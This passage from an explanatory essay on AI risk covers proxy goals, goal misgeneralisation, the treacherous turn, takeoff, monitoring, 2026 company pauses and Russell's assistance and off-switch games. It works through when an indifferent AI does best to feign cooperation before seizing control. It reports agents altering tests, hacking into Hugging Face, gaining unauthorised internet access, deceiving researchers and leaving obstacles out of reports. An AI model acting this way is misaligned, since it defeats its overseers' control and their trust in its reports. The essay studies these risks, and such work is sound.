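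The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent. An agent that learned people would hate to be poisoned with arsenic would then learn nothing about their attitude to cyanide. Marklund and colleagues admit this limitation and extend the result to grouped outcomes, where an agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the required information could still be enormous, because a group may be no easier to achieve than any one of its members.

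That reply works if the outcomes in a group are all achievable or all unachievable, but often only some are. A doctor who can't cure a patient with one drug may succeed with another, and the patient will hardly care which. If a broad group of equally good outcomes were achievable half the time, the same formula would require fewer than five bits. Another assumption is that people's preferences are independent of what an agent can achieve. People have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves, so some things they like may be unusually easy to provide.

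The grid example shows how an objective that looks reasonable can fail. The program's proxy goal is to have few power cuts and code that passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and the equipment shuts itself down. The program loosens the limits to reduce the number of cuts and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who noticed this trick could easily forbid it, but nobody can list all the other tricks in advance.

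Limited capability can make a flawed objective both safe and useful. In a result they call Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information a proxy contains, some proxy and some level of optimisation will do better than an agent that knows nothing. They assume only that some of the policies that look equally good to such an agent are in fact better than others. In the logarithm example, a machine too weak to push x beyond 8 would leave people much better off than a stronger one. Developers apply a similar idea when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop the training early. The proof shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it, and stopping early gives up some of what a more capable machine could do.

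### Goals that nobody wrote down

Chatbots have no written objective. Developers commonly train a neural network to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward when training the chatbot. Marklund and colleagues count this as a proxy objective too, because the network only approximates what people prefer. But developers usually stop adjusting the chatbot after training and release it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that it is then not explicitly optimising any objective, and they leave open when such a system would be safe.

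Training can also instil the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Thorstad describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys in a simple game. The designers rewarded it for opening chests, as they intended, but collecting keys helped it do so, and it came to value keys as well. In an environment full of keys, it collected those and ignored the chests. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and in new environments it cut down the forest.

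Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Several goals fitted the training situations equally well, and the one the agent learned led to unintended behaviour in other situations. The objective was already correct, so stating it better would not have helped.

Yudkowsky and Soares made this kind of failure central to their 2025 book. They argue that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that training will leave a system with goals nobody chose. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who passed on their genes. The people it produced enjoy sweet food and sex but do not care above all about passing on their genes, and they later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

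The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. It is weaker as a forecast, because natural selection had no plan and could not examine its results, while developers can test a system, notice that it hoards keys, and retrain it with more keys in the environment. But developers can correct only what their tests reveal, and no test can put a system in a situation where it really is more powerful than all its makers.

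Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. The agents in the chest and tree examples were very simple, whereas text about nearly every area of human knowledge gives a system trained on it many reasons why keys matter less than what they open. He also insists that the size of the error matters. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control over their future, or value something else so much that achieving it outweighed that loss. He knows of no misgeneralisation nearly that severe.

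So the argument for indifference still applies when objectives are trained rather than written, but less precisely. If a trained system maximised a fixed goal that met the conditions of one of the theorems, that theorem would apply wherever the goal came from. But neither theorem gives a reason to think that training produces systems that maximise anything.

### Don't language models know what we mean?

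Critics of the cancer example argue that a machine clever enough to test millions of drugs on everyone alive would surely realise that people did not intend this. Bostrom could only guess at how such a machine would interpret a request when he wrote *Superintelligence*, but people can now ask a machine directly.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he considered far from the best available, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, explaining that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering, not to create unnecessary harm. Thorstad connects this with a 2023 argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models have a consistently high degree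 of moral understanding, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, made a similar argument in 2023. He pointed out that GPT-4 could judge fairly well whether an outcome was good by ordinary human standards, and that people could consult those judgements directly. He thought many writers on AI risk had expected it to be much harder to get a usable account of human values, but he did not claim that this solved the whole problem.

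Bostrom anticipated this objection. In his happiness example, he grants that the machine may well understand that people did not want electrodes in their brains. But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It "will care about what we meant only instrumentally", for example because knowing the programmers' intentions helps it seem cooperative until they can no longer stop it.

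People often understand an intention without sharing it. A tax adviser may know what the legislature wanted a rule to achieve and use that knowledge to get round it. Similarly, a biologist who knows what natural selection favours can still decide not to have children.

Bostrom is right that a system can understand what people want without caring about it, which limits what Thorstad's question can show. A system that cared about people would refuse to give them tumours, but so might one that had only learned which answers people approve of. The question was also hypothetical, and GPT-4o was not running a laboratory or being rewarded for a faster cure. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of coding agents that altered the tests their work had to pass, and those agents could presumably have explained what the tests were for.

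But Bostrom's reply doesn't show that language models lack concern for people either. Bostrom assumes that the machine already has a badly stated final goal. In his example, programmers put that goal into code before the machine understands what happiness is, and by the time it understands, it may be too powerful for anyone to correct. With language models, the order is different. The model first acquires a fairly good idea of what people mean by happiness from the text it reads, while it is still weak. Developers then train it to behave in particular ways, and they can refer to that idea during the training.

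A user who types "cure cancer as quickly as possible" is also not giving the model a final goal in Bostrom's sense. The model interprets the request using habits acquired in training, much as an employee interprets a manager's instruction. Years earlier, one participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* pointed out that a literal-minded machine would be odd, and suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". A machine that couldn't understand that condition would be no more likely to understand "paperclip".

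The cancer example is therefore a poor prediction of how a language model would treat a request, but it may still describe a system that developers train heavily and reward only for finding cures. In that case the danger comes from what the training rewards, and the wording of the user's request hardly matters.

Developers could base part of a system's reward on another model's judgment of whether its plans are what people would want. This uses far more information about people than an engineer could put in a list of attributes. The judge is still a proxy, and a capable system may find the cases in which it is wrong. If the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, a system that proposes ten plans will probably never find such a mistake. Among a million harmful plans, about a thousand would pass, and if any of them scored higher than every good plan, a system that searched for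 the highest score would choose it. Keeping the search close to plans that people might have thought of reduces this risk, but it rules out many of the unexpected cures that made the system worth building.

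## Would people notice the problem and stop the system in time?

Developers test their systems, and they can retrain or switch off one that behaves badly. A wrong goal therefore leads to catastrophe only if developers fail to notice it or notice it too late to act. Bostrom's 2014 book gives a reason to expect each failure. A system with a bad goal may behave well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves that goal, and then change its behaviour once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The first superintelligence may also gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else large enough to let it take control of the world.

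### Why a system might wait

In the book extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones have occasional accidents. The accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where it also behaves better as it gets smarter. They let it out, relying on a pattern that holds only for weak systems, and it takes over.

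According to *Treacherous Turn*, a short article on the AI Alignment Forum, an agent that cannot yet take what it wants by force may do best by cooperating and trading. Suppose an indifferent system would gain 1 if it took control and 0 if it tried and failed. Cooperating gains it only time. Its chance of success rises as it becomes more capable, but each year there is a 10% chance that its developers replace it for an unrelated reason.

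| Years of cooperation first | Chance an attempt would succeed | Chance the system is still in use | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 2 | 60% | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 66% |
| 4 | 95% | 66% | 62% |

The system does best to cooperate for three years and then act. With these figures, acting at once is best only if the yearly chance of replacement is above 90%. Real companies replace their leading models every few months, which might push an impatient system into an early attempt that would probably fail and alert everyone. But Bostrom points out that a system may not mind being replaced if it expects its successor to have a similar goal.

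A treacherous turn doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. In another version of Bostrom's happiness example, an AI sincerely pleases its sponsor with helpful answers and money until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Earlier tests couldn't have revealed a hidden intention, because the AI didn't have one.

### Is good behaviour evidence of good goals?

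A clean test record is useful evidence only if an indifferent system would probably have failed a test. Suppose a developer thinks a system is as likely to care about people as to be indifferent to them, and any system that cares would pass every test. If 90% of indifferent systems would fail at least one test, a clean record raises the probability that this system cares to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If only 10% would fail, the probability rises to only about 53%. Tests should therefore be most informative about systems too weak to understand what the testers are looking for.

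Steven Pinker thinks that stories of runaway AI leave out ordinary engineering. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he finds it odd to suppose that people could be brilliant enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Engineers test cars and aircraft and correct the problems they find, and both have become much safer. But in Bostrom's scenario, the researchers also test their system carefully. They wrongly assume that it will behave the same way once they no longer have power over it, a problem that engineers don't face when they test aircraft.

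Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, worries that this answer to Pinker's kind of objection proves too much. He compares it to sceptical theism, which defends belief in God by arguing that human minds are too limited to tell whether apparently pointless suffering is really pointless. Critics answer that, if so, a believer who found a dying child in the woods couldn't know whether to help. Similarly, if good behaviour is never evidence that an AI is safe, a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be biding its time. In Danaher's view, either this is absurd and Bostrom should revise his idea, or Bostrom is right and people should shut down AI research now.

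Good behaviour can be strong evidence of safety in one system and weak evidence in another. A program that can steer a car but cannot hold a conversation is unlikely to manage long-term deception. Danaher also likens Bostrom's position to David Hume's doubt about whether past sunrises show that the sun will rise tomorrow, but a capable AI system, unlike the sun, might know that it is being watched. Language models sometimes recognise tests, and OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

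The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects a "sordid stumble" before any treacherous turn. He thinks a system without human values will reveal this through clumsy bad behaviour before it can deceive people. That seems likely if capabilities grow gradually, and it would warn developers. They would still have to work out whether their corrections had changed the system's goal or only removed the visible signs of it.

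### How quickly could one system pull ahead?

Even a successful deception would matter less if other people and systems could overpower the deceiver. Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the speed of takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. He represents its speed as

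rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Self-improvement alone is not enough to produce an intelligence explosion. The speed of progress depends on optimisation power, which is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI does its own research, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence then grows exponentially. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that recalcitrance grows in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly.

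The faster AI capability grows, the bigger the advantage a head start gives. If one company is six months ahead of its rival, its system is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The rival may then have no time to catch up before the leader's system acts.

Paul Christiano doubts that takeoff will be sudden. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. If he is right, less capable AI will have transformed the economy before any system could take over. People around the world would have years of experience with powerful AI, and the leading developer's rivals would have strong systems of their own. A gradual takeoff could still end badly if people handed more and more control to AI during those years.

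Progress in 2026 has come through a series of public releases, which looks more like the gradual progress Christiano describes than a takeoff over a weekend. But AI has begun to contribute to its own improvement. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. We can't infer from this how fast later progress will be, because nobody knows how quickly recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, will grow.

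### Normal technology and rival systems

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden takeover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and argue that people can limit that power. They expect companies to require a system to prove reliable at less important decisions before trusting it with important ones, and a system that took instructions too literally would fail that test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as a serious engineering problem and recommend several layers of defence that would work even if a system had bad goals.

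The objection that people would stop the system in time is a good one against the story in which a factory owner gives an untried superintelligence the goal of making paperclips. It is less effective against the treacherous turn, since a patient system would do well at less important jobs until people trusted it with more important ones. AI systems also acquire some power that people don't give them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had given them access.

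Other AI systems might provide a check that humans could not. If several systems had similar abilities, one that tried to seize control would face opposition from the rest, and its developers could use the others to watch it. OpenAI already does something like this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and refer possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

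Systems that check one another protect people only if enough of them side with people. Copies of one model may share blind spots, and several indifferent systems could agree to divide the world among themselves. The monitoring can also have faults. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

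### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne organise these possibilities into four "survival stories". In the first, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the second, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In the third, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the fourth, people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity. The philosophers define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population or the loss of human control over the future within the next few thousand years. They raise difficulties for all four stories.

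Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of coming true, given that the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the risk depends heavily on whether the failures tend to occur together. For example, a system that behaves well while it waits for a chance to pursue its own goals is both badly aligned and hard to detect. If misaligned systems are so hard to catch that oversight has only a 10% chance of working, the risk rises to 0.5³ × 0.9, or about 11%.

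Cappelen and colleagues object to the third story by arguing that companies will build AI workers to promote some people's welfare over other people's, which will bring the systems into conflict with humans. In *Defending Alignment*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Rory Svarc of Arb Research replies that they have not seriously damaged the story. Nation states also favour some people and fight others, he argues, and this alone is no reason to expect them to destroy humanity. He thinks anyone who predicts destruction should describe how the conflict would lead to it. Like Thorstad, he adds that an agent can want some power without wanting as much as possible.

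Svarc also objects to Cappelen and colleagues' evidence about training. They cite Rohin Shah and colleagues on goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the problem. In one, a language model asks the user a needless question before working out a sum. Cappelen and colleagues also cite a list of AI failures to criticise training on human feedback, but half the cases predate that method.

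Svarc is right that conflict need not mean destruction. His comparison with states is weaker, because states consist of people and need them as workers and soldiers, while a sufficiently advanced AI might not need people at all. Since he defends only the alignment story, he leaves open whether people could stop a system with bad goals.

### What AI companies did after the warnings of 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether companies slow down when something goes wrong. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but stressed in *pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products. Anthropic,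 which makes the Claude models, said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for further weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

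OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's own explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was milder. The company said it was dissatisfied with how well the model was "staying within scope and authorization" and with how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with tighter limits on help with hacking. The company knew from its tests that the new model left obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and reporting was one of the areas that had worried it in September.

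These decisions suggest that companies will sometimes act on a warning. Each was expensive, and testers caught GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. But the interruptions lasted only days or weeks, and most followed misconduct that people had already seen, so they are weak evidence about what a company would do if a system gave no sign of trouble.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company's latest delay, by contrast, "was not caused by any safety incidents". On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, for its next flagship model until at least January. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment first, and would wait longer if progress by January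 was unsatisfactory. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article, he wants a law requiring companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. This would slow the feedback that a fast takeoff depends on. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit as safety methods improved, and the first test for raising it would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

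Competition makes any limit on AI development hard to keep. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors, and slower development would also save the leading companies some of the rapidly rising cost of new models. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. If competitors agree to pause together, the authorities may treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

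## How does Russell propose to build machines that serve human preferences?

Tests and pauses can only catch a system whose goals have already gone wrong. Russell wants to change how engineers build such systems, so that a machine never treats any statement of its goal as final. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he gives the three principles of his proposal, which come from *Human Compatible*. In slightly simpler words, they are:

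1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything people care about in how the future might go. He defines "behaviour" just as broadly, to include requests, commands, permissions, inaction, the things people make and the institutions they set up. For instance, a fence round a flower bed is evidence that somebody doesn't want people walking on the bed.

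What the first principle requires depends on facts about people that the machine has to find out, so the proposal can be consistent even though that principle is itself a fixed objective. Similarly, a servant told to carry out the wishes in a sealed envelope has a fixed instruction but good reason to listen to anyone who knows what the envelope contains. Russell treats the standard model as a special case of his own, suitable for tasks such as chess, where people can state the whole objective in advance.

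### What "provably beneficial" means

Russell wants machines that are "provably beneficial". In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he proposes that researchers define a formal problem, assume that a robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that a person is better off with the robot than without it. They would then make the problem more realistic step by step.

The proof is therefore about a model, and to apply Russell's theorems to an actual machine, someone would have to show that the machine solves the formal problem and that real people behave enough like the person in the model.

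### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the formal problem, which researchers now call an assistance game. Russell was one of the four authors. The game has two players, a person and a robot. In each round both choose an action, and the two actions together (sometimes with an element of chance) determine what happens next. Both players receive the same payoff,

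R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the present situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each value θ might have, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the person does something:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ).

Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to its owner preferring coffee and 50% to tea. Its model predicts that a coffee drinker will reach for the grinder on 80% of mornings and a tea drinker on 10%. If the owner reaches for the grinder, the probability that the owner prefers coffee rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

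A robot in this position has reason to ask questions, because an answer may prevent a mistake and usually takes little effort to get. Uncertainty alone would not give it that reason, since a robot that could never learn more about θ might as well average the payoff over all the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed objective. Russell therefore says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that his machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it is running.

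A later version of Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* asks how a robot so uncertain about human preferences could do anything useful when someone tells it to fetch coffee. The request is evidence that, other things being equal, the person values coffee more than the robot had supposed. The robot still doesn't know how much the person values the vase on the hall table, but it doesn't need to if it walks around it. Russell adds that leaving things as they are is usually good, because people have largely arranged them to their liking.

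This is an improvement on an objective that leaves the vase out, under which breaking it is no loss. But the robot's caution depends on Russell's last point. If the robot thought a change was as likely to please people as to upset them, and by the same amount, it would have no reason to avoid the change.

The model also gives a robot no reason to wirehead by holding its reward signal at the maximum. In an assistance game, the signal is a human action that gives evidence about the true payoff, so a robot that fixed the signal would gain nothing and lose a source of information.

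### Why the robot should not simply copy people

Russell had earlier worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using this method alone. The first is that a robot that infers from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee may come to want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have some. The assistance game easily fixes this by making the robot's objective the person's reward.

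The second flaw is that the method assumes the person behaves as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. A good one would slow down, show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate.

An example from the paper, with money values from Russell's later slides, shows that teaching a robot can be worthwhile. A woman values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51 cents. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot has the information that the two values add up to a dollar, but it assigns equal probability to every way of dividing that dollar.

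If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth $1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth $45.90 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth $50. Her total is then $51.00 instead of $46.92. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 45 and 55 cents to her, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. Because they share the payoff, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

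### The off-switch game

Russell's best-known argument for uncertainty begins with a robot whose only objective, under the standard model, is to fetch coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If disabling the switch has no drawback, doing so raises the robot's expected value by 0.05, from 0.95 to 1.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask what the robot would do if it were working for the person's benefit and unsure what that was. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. It has three options:

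- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational person who knows U will allow the plan if U is at least 0 and stop it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot doesn't know U, so it compares averages over everything U might be:

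- waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)];
- the better of acting and switching off is worth max(E[U], 0).

The average of max(U, 0) can never be smaller than E[U] or 0, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 whatever U turns out to be. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

Russell's own example, from *Human Compatible*, is about a digital assistant that could book its owner an expensive hotel. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats it before criticising the theorem. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to the owner, with every value in that range equally likely. The average is 10, so booking at once is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the owner approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average.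 In the other 40% of cases the owner refuses and the payoff is 0. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

which is 8 more than booking at once. The 8 comes entirely from avoiding bad bookings, since there was a 40% chance of one and it would have cost the owner 20 on average.

The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. In the table below, the booking is always worth 10 on average, but the range of possible values gets narrower.

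| What the booking might be worth | Booking at once | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 to 21 | 10 | 10.02 | 0.02 |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that is certain the booking is worth 10 gains nothing by asking. It also loses nothing if the owner always chooses correctly and asking has no downside. But if waiting has any downside, or the owner might refuse a good booking by mistake, the assistant has a reason to go ahead without permission. The same is true of an assistant that doesn't know the exact value but is sure it is positive.

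The result also depends on the robot treating the person's decision as information. Suppose lightning has a 40% chance of stopping the assistant from making the hotel booking. Lightning would stop good and bad bookings alike, so the risk reduces the expected payoff from 10 to 6. The assistant would therefore have reason to protect itself from lightning but not from its owner, although either might stop it.

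Designers could try to make a machine accept being switched off without relying on uncertainty. They could reward it for shutting down, but a large enough reward would give it a reason to get itself switched off when people needed it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and others had earlier tried adjusting a fixed utility function, which at best produced a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, has a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to press it.

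Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it safer but less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss in usefulness grew when it had more actions to choose from.

### Beyond toy problems

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan for possible changes both in the world and in its own beliefs about the person. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows θ. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes this sort of planning as too demanding for a robot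 to do while it is working.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), from a Berkeley group that includes Russell, reports the largest test so far. It uses a game modelled on Minecraft, in which a person and an assistant build a house from blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had considered fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

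A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this change could be dangerous. The assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself, an incentive it doesn't have when the two share a reward.

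Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next move. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the game-playing program, uses both predictions to plan ahead. The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated person. To build the simulation, they recorded five people building houses, and they found that the most useful version combined imitation of these recordings with some planning.

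Working with that simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating an expert human helper built about 3% and saved the person only four actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed other misplaced ones without being told.

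This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while uncertain about an enormous number of possible goals, but much weaker evidence about human preferences in general. The researchers had a collection of houses from which the assistant could learn what people tend to build, and they could score every block exactly. Nobody has a comparable collection of complete human preferences or a way to score a future against them.

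*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea closer to ordinary AI assistants by treating a conversation as an assistance game. Its program, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what a user might mean by an ambiguous request and to estimate how likely each meaning is. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking. In the hotel example, such a program would ask if the question cost the owner less than 8.

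On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often determined that asking first had no advantage. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications the more they reasoned. Language models played the users in these tests, so people may respond differently, but the results suggest that longer reasoning alone does not make a model check what users want.

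Theorists have also kept working on the underlying game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, and gives efficient methods for each to learn a nearly optimal strategy without a central planner.

### How training on human feedback compares

Chatbot developers already use a method that resembles Russell's proposal, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They reward a chatbot according to a neural network's predictions of what people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes an early version in which the system acts, people compare short segments of its behaviour, and the estimate of the reward improves as the cycle repeats. As in Russell's third principle, the system learns about preferences from human behaviour, and nobody has to write the objective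 down.

In an assistance game the payoff is what the person actually wants, while in RLHF it is a prediction of what a rater will approve. If a chatbot writes a program with a bug and the rater approves it without noticing, the training reinforces the answer. In an assistance game the same bug would lower the payoff even if nobody noticed it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF can encourage deception, because an answer that fools the rater scores as well as a correct one.

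RLHF also usually drops the uncertainty that Russell's proposal depends on, because developers commonly treat the reward network's predictions as the true objective. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a version that tracks the uncertainty in those predictions and chooses the responses from which it can learn most. This might achieve the same results with a thousandth of the data. But here the uncertainty is used to make training more efficient, rather than to give the finished chatbot a reason to defer to people.

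Another difference is that raters typically judge one answer at a time, so a clarifying question may look worse than a confident answer even if it would have led to a better result later in the conversation. Chatbots still learn about a user's wishes during a conversation and often change course when the user objects, much as Russell would want. But they do so because training has made such responses likely, so the off-switch theorem does not guarantee that they will keep doing it when the stakes are higher.

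Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing RLHF with an assistance game for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task that the chatbot can't see. A second model, which knows the task, would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then benefit from asking good questions but not from fooling the user. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would give the chatbot a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

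The plan directly addresses two of RLHF's weaknesses, but the judge or tests would still be a proxy objective, and goal misgeneralisation would remain possible.

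## When does Russell's guarantee fail?

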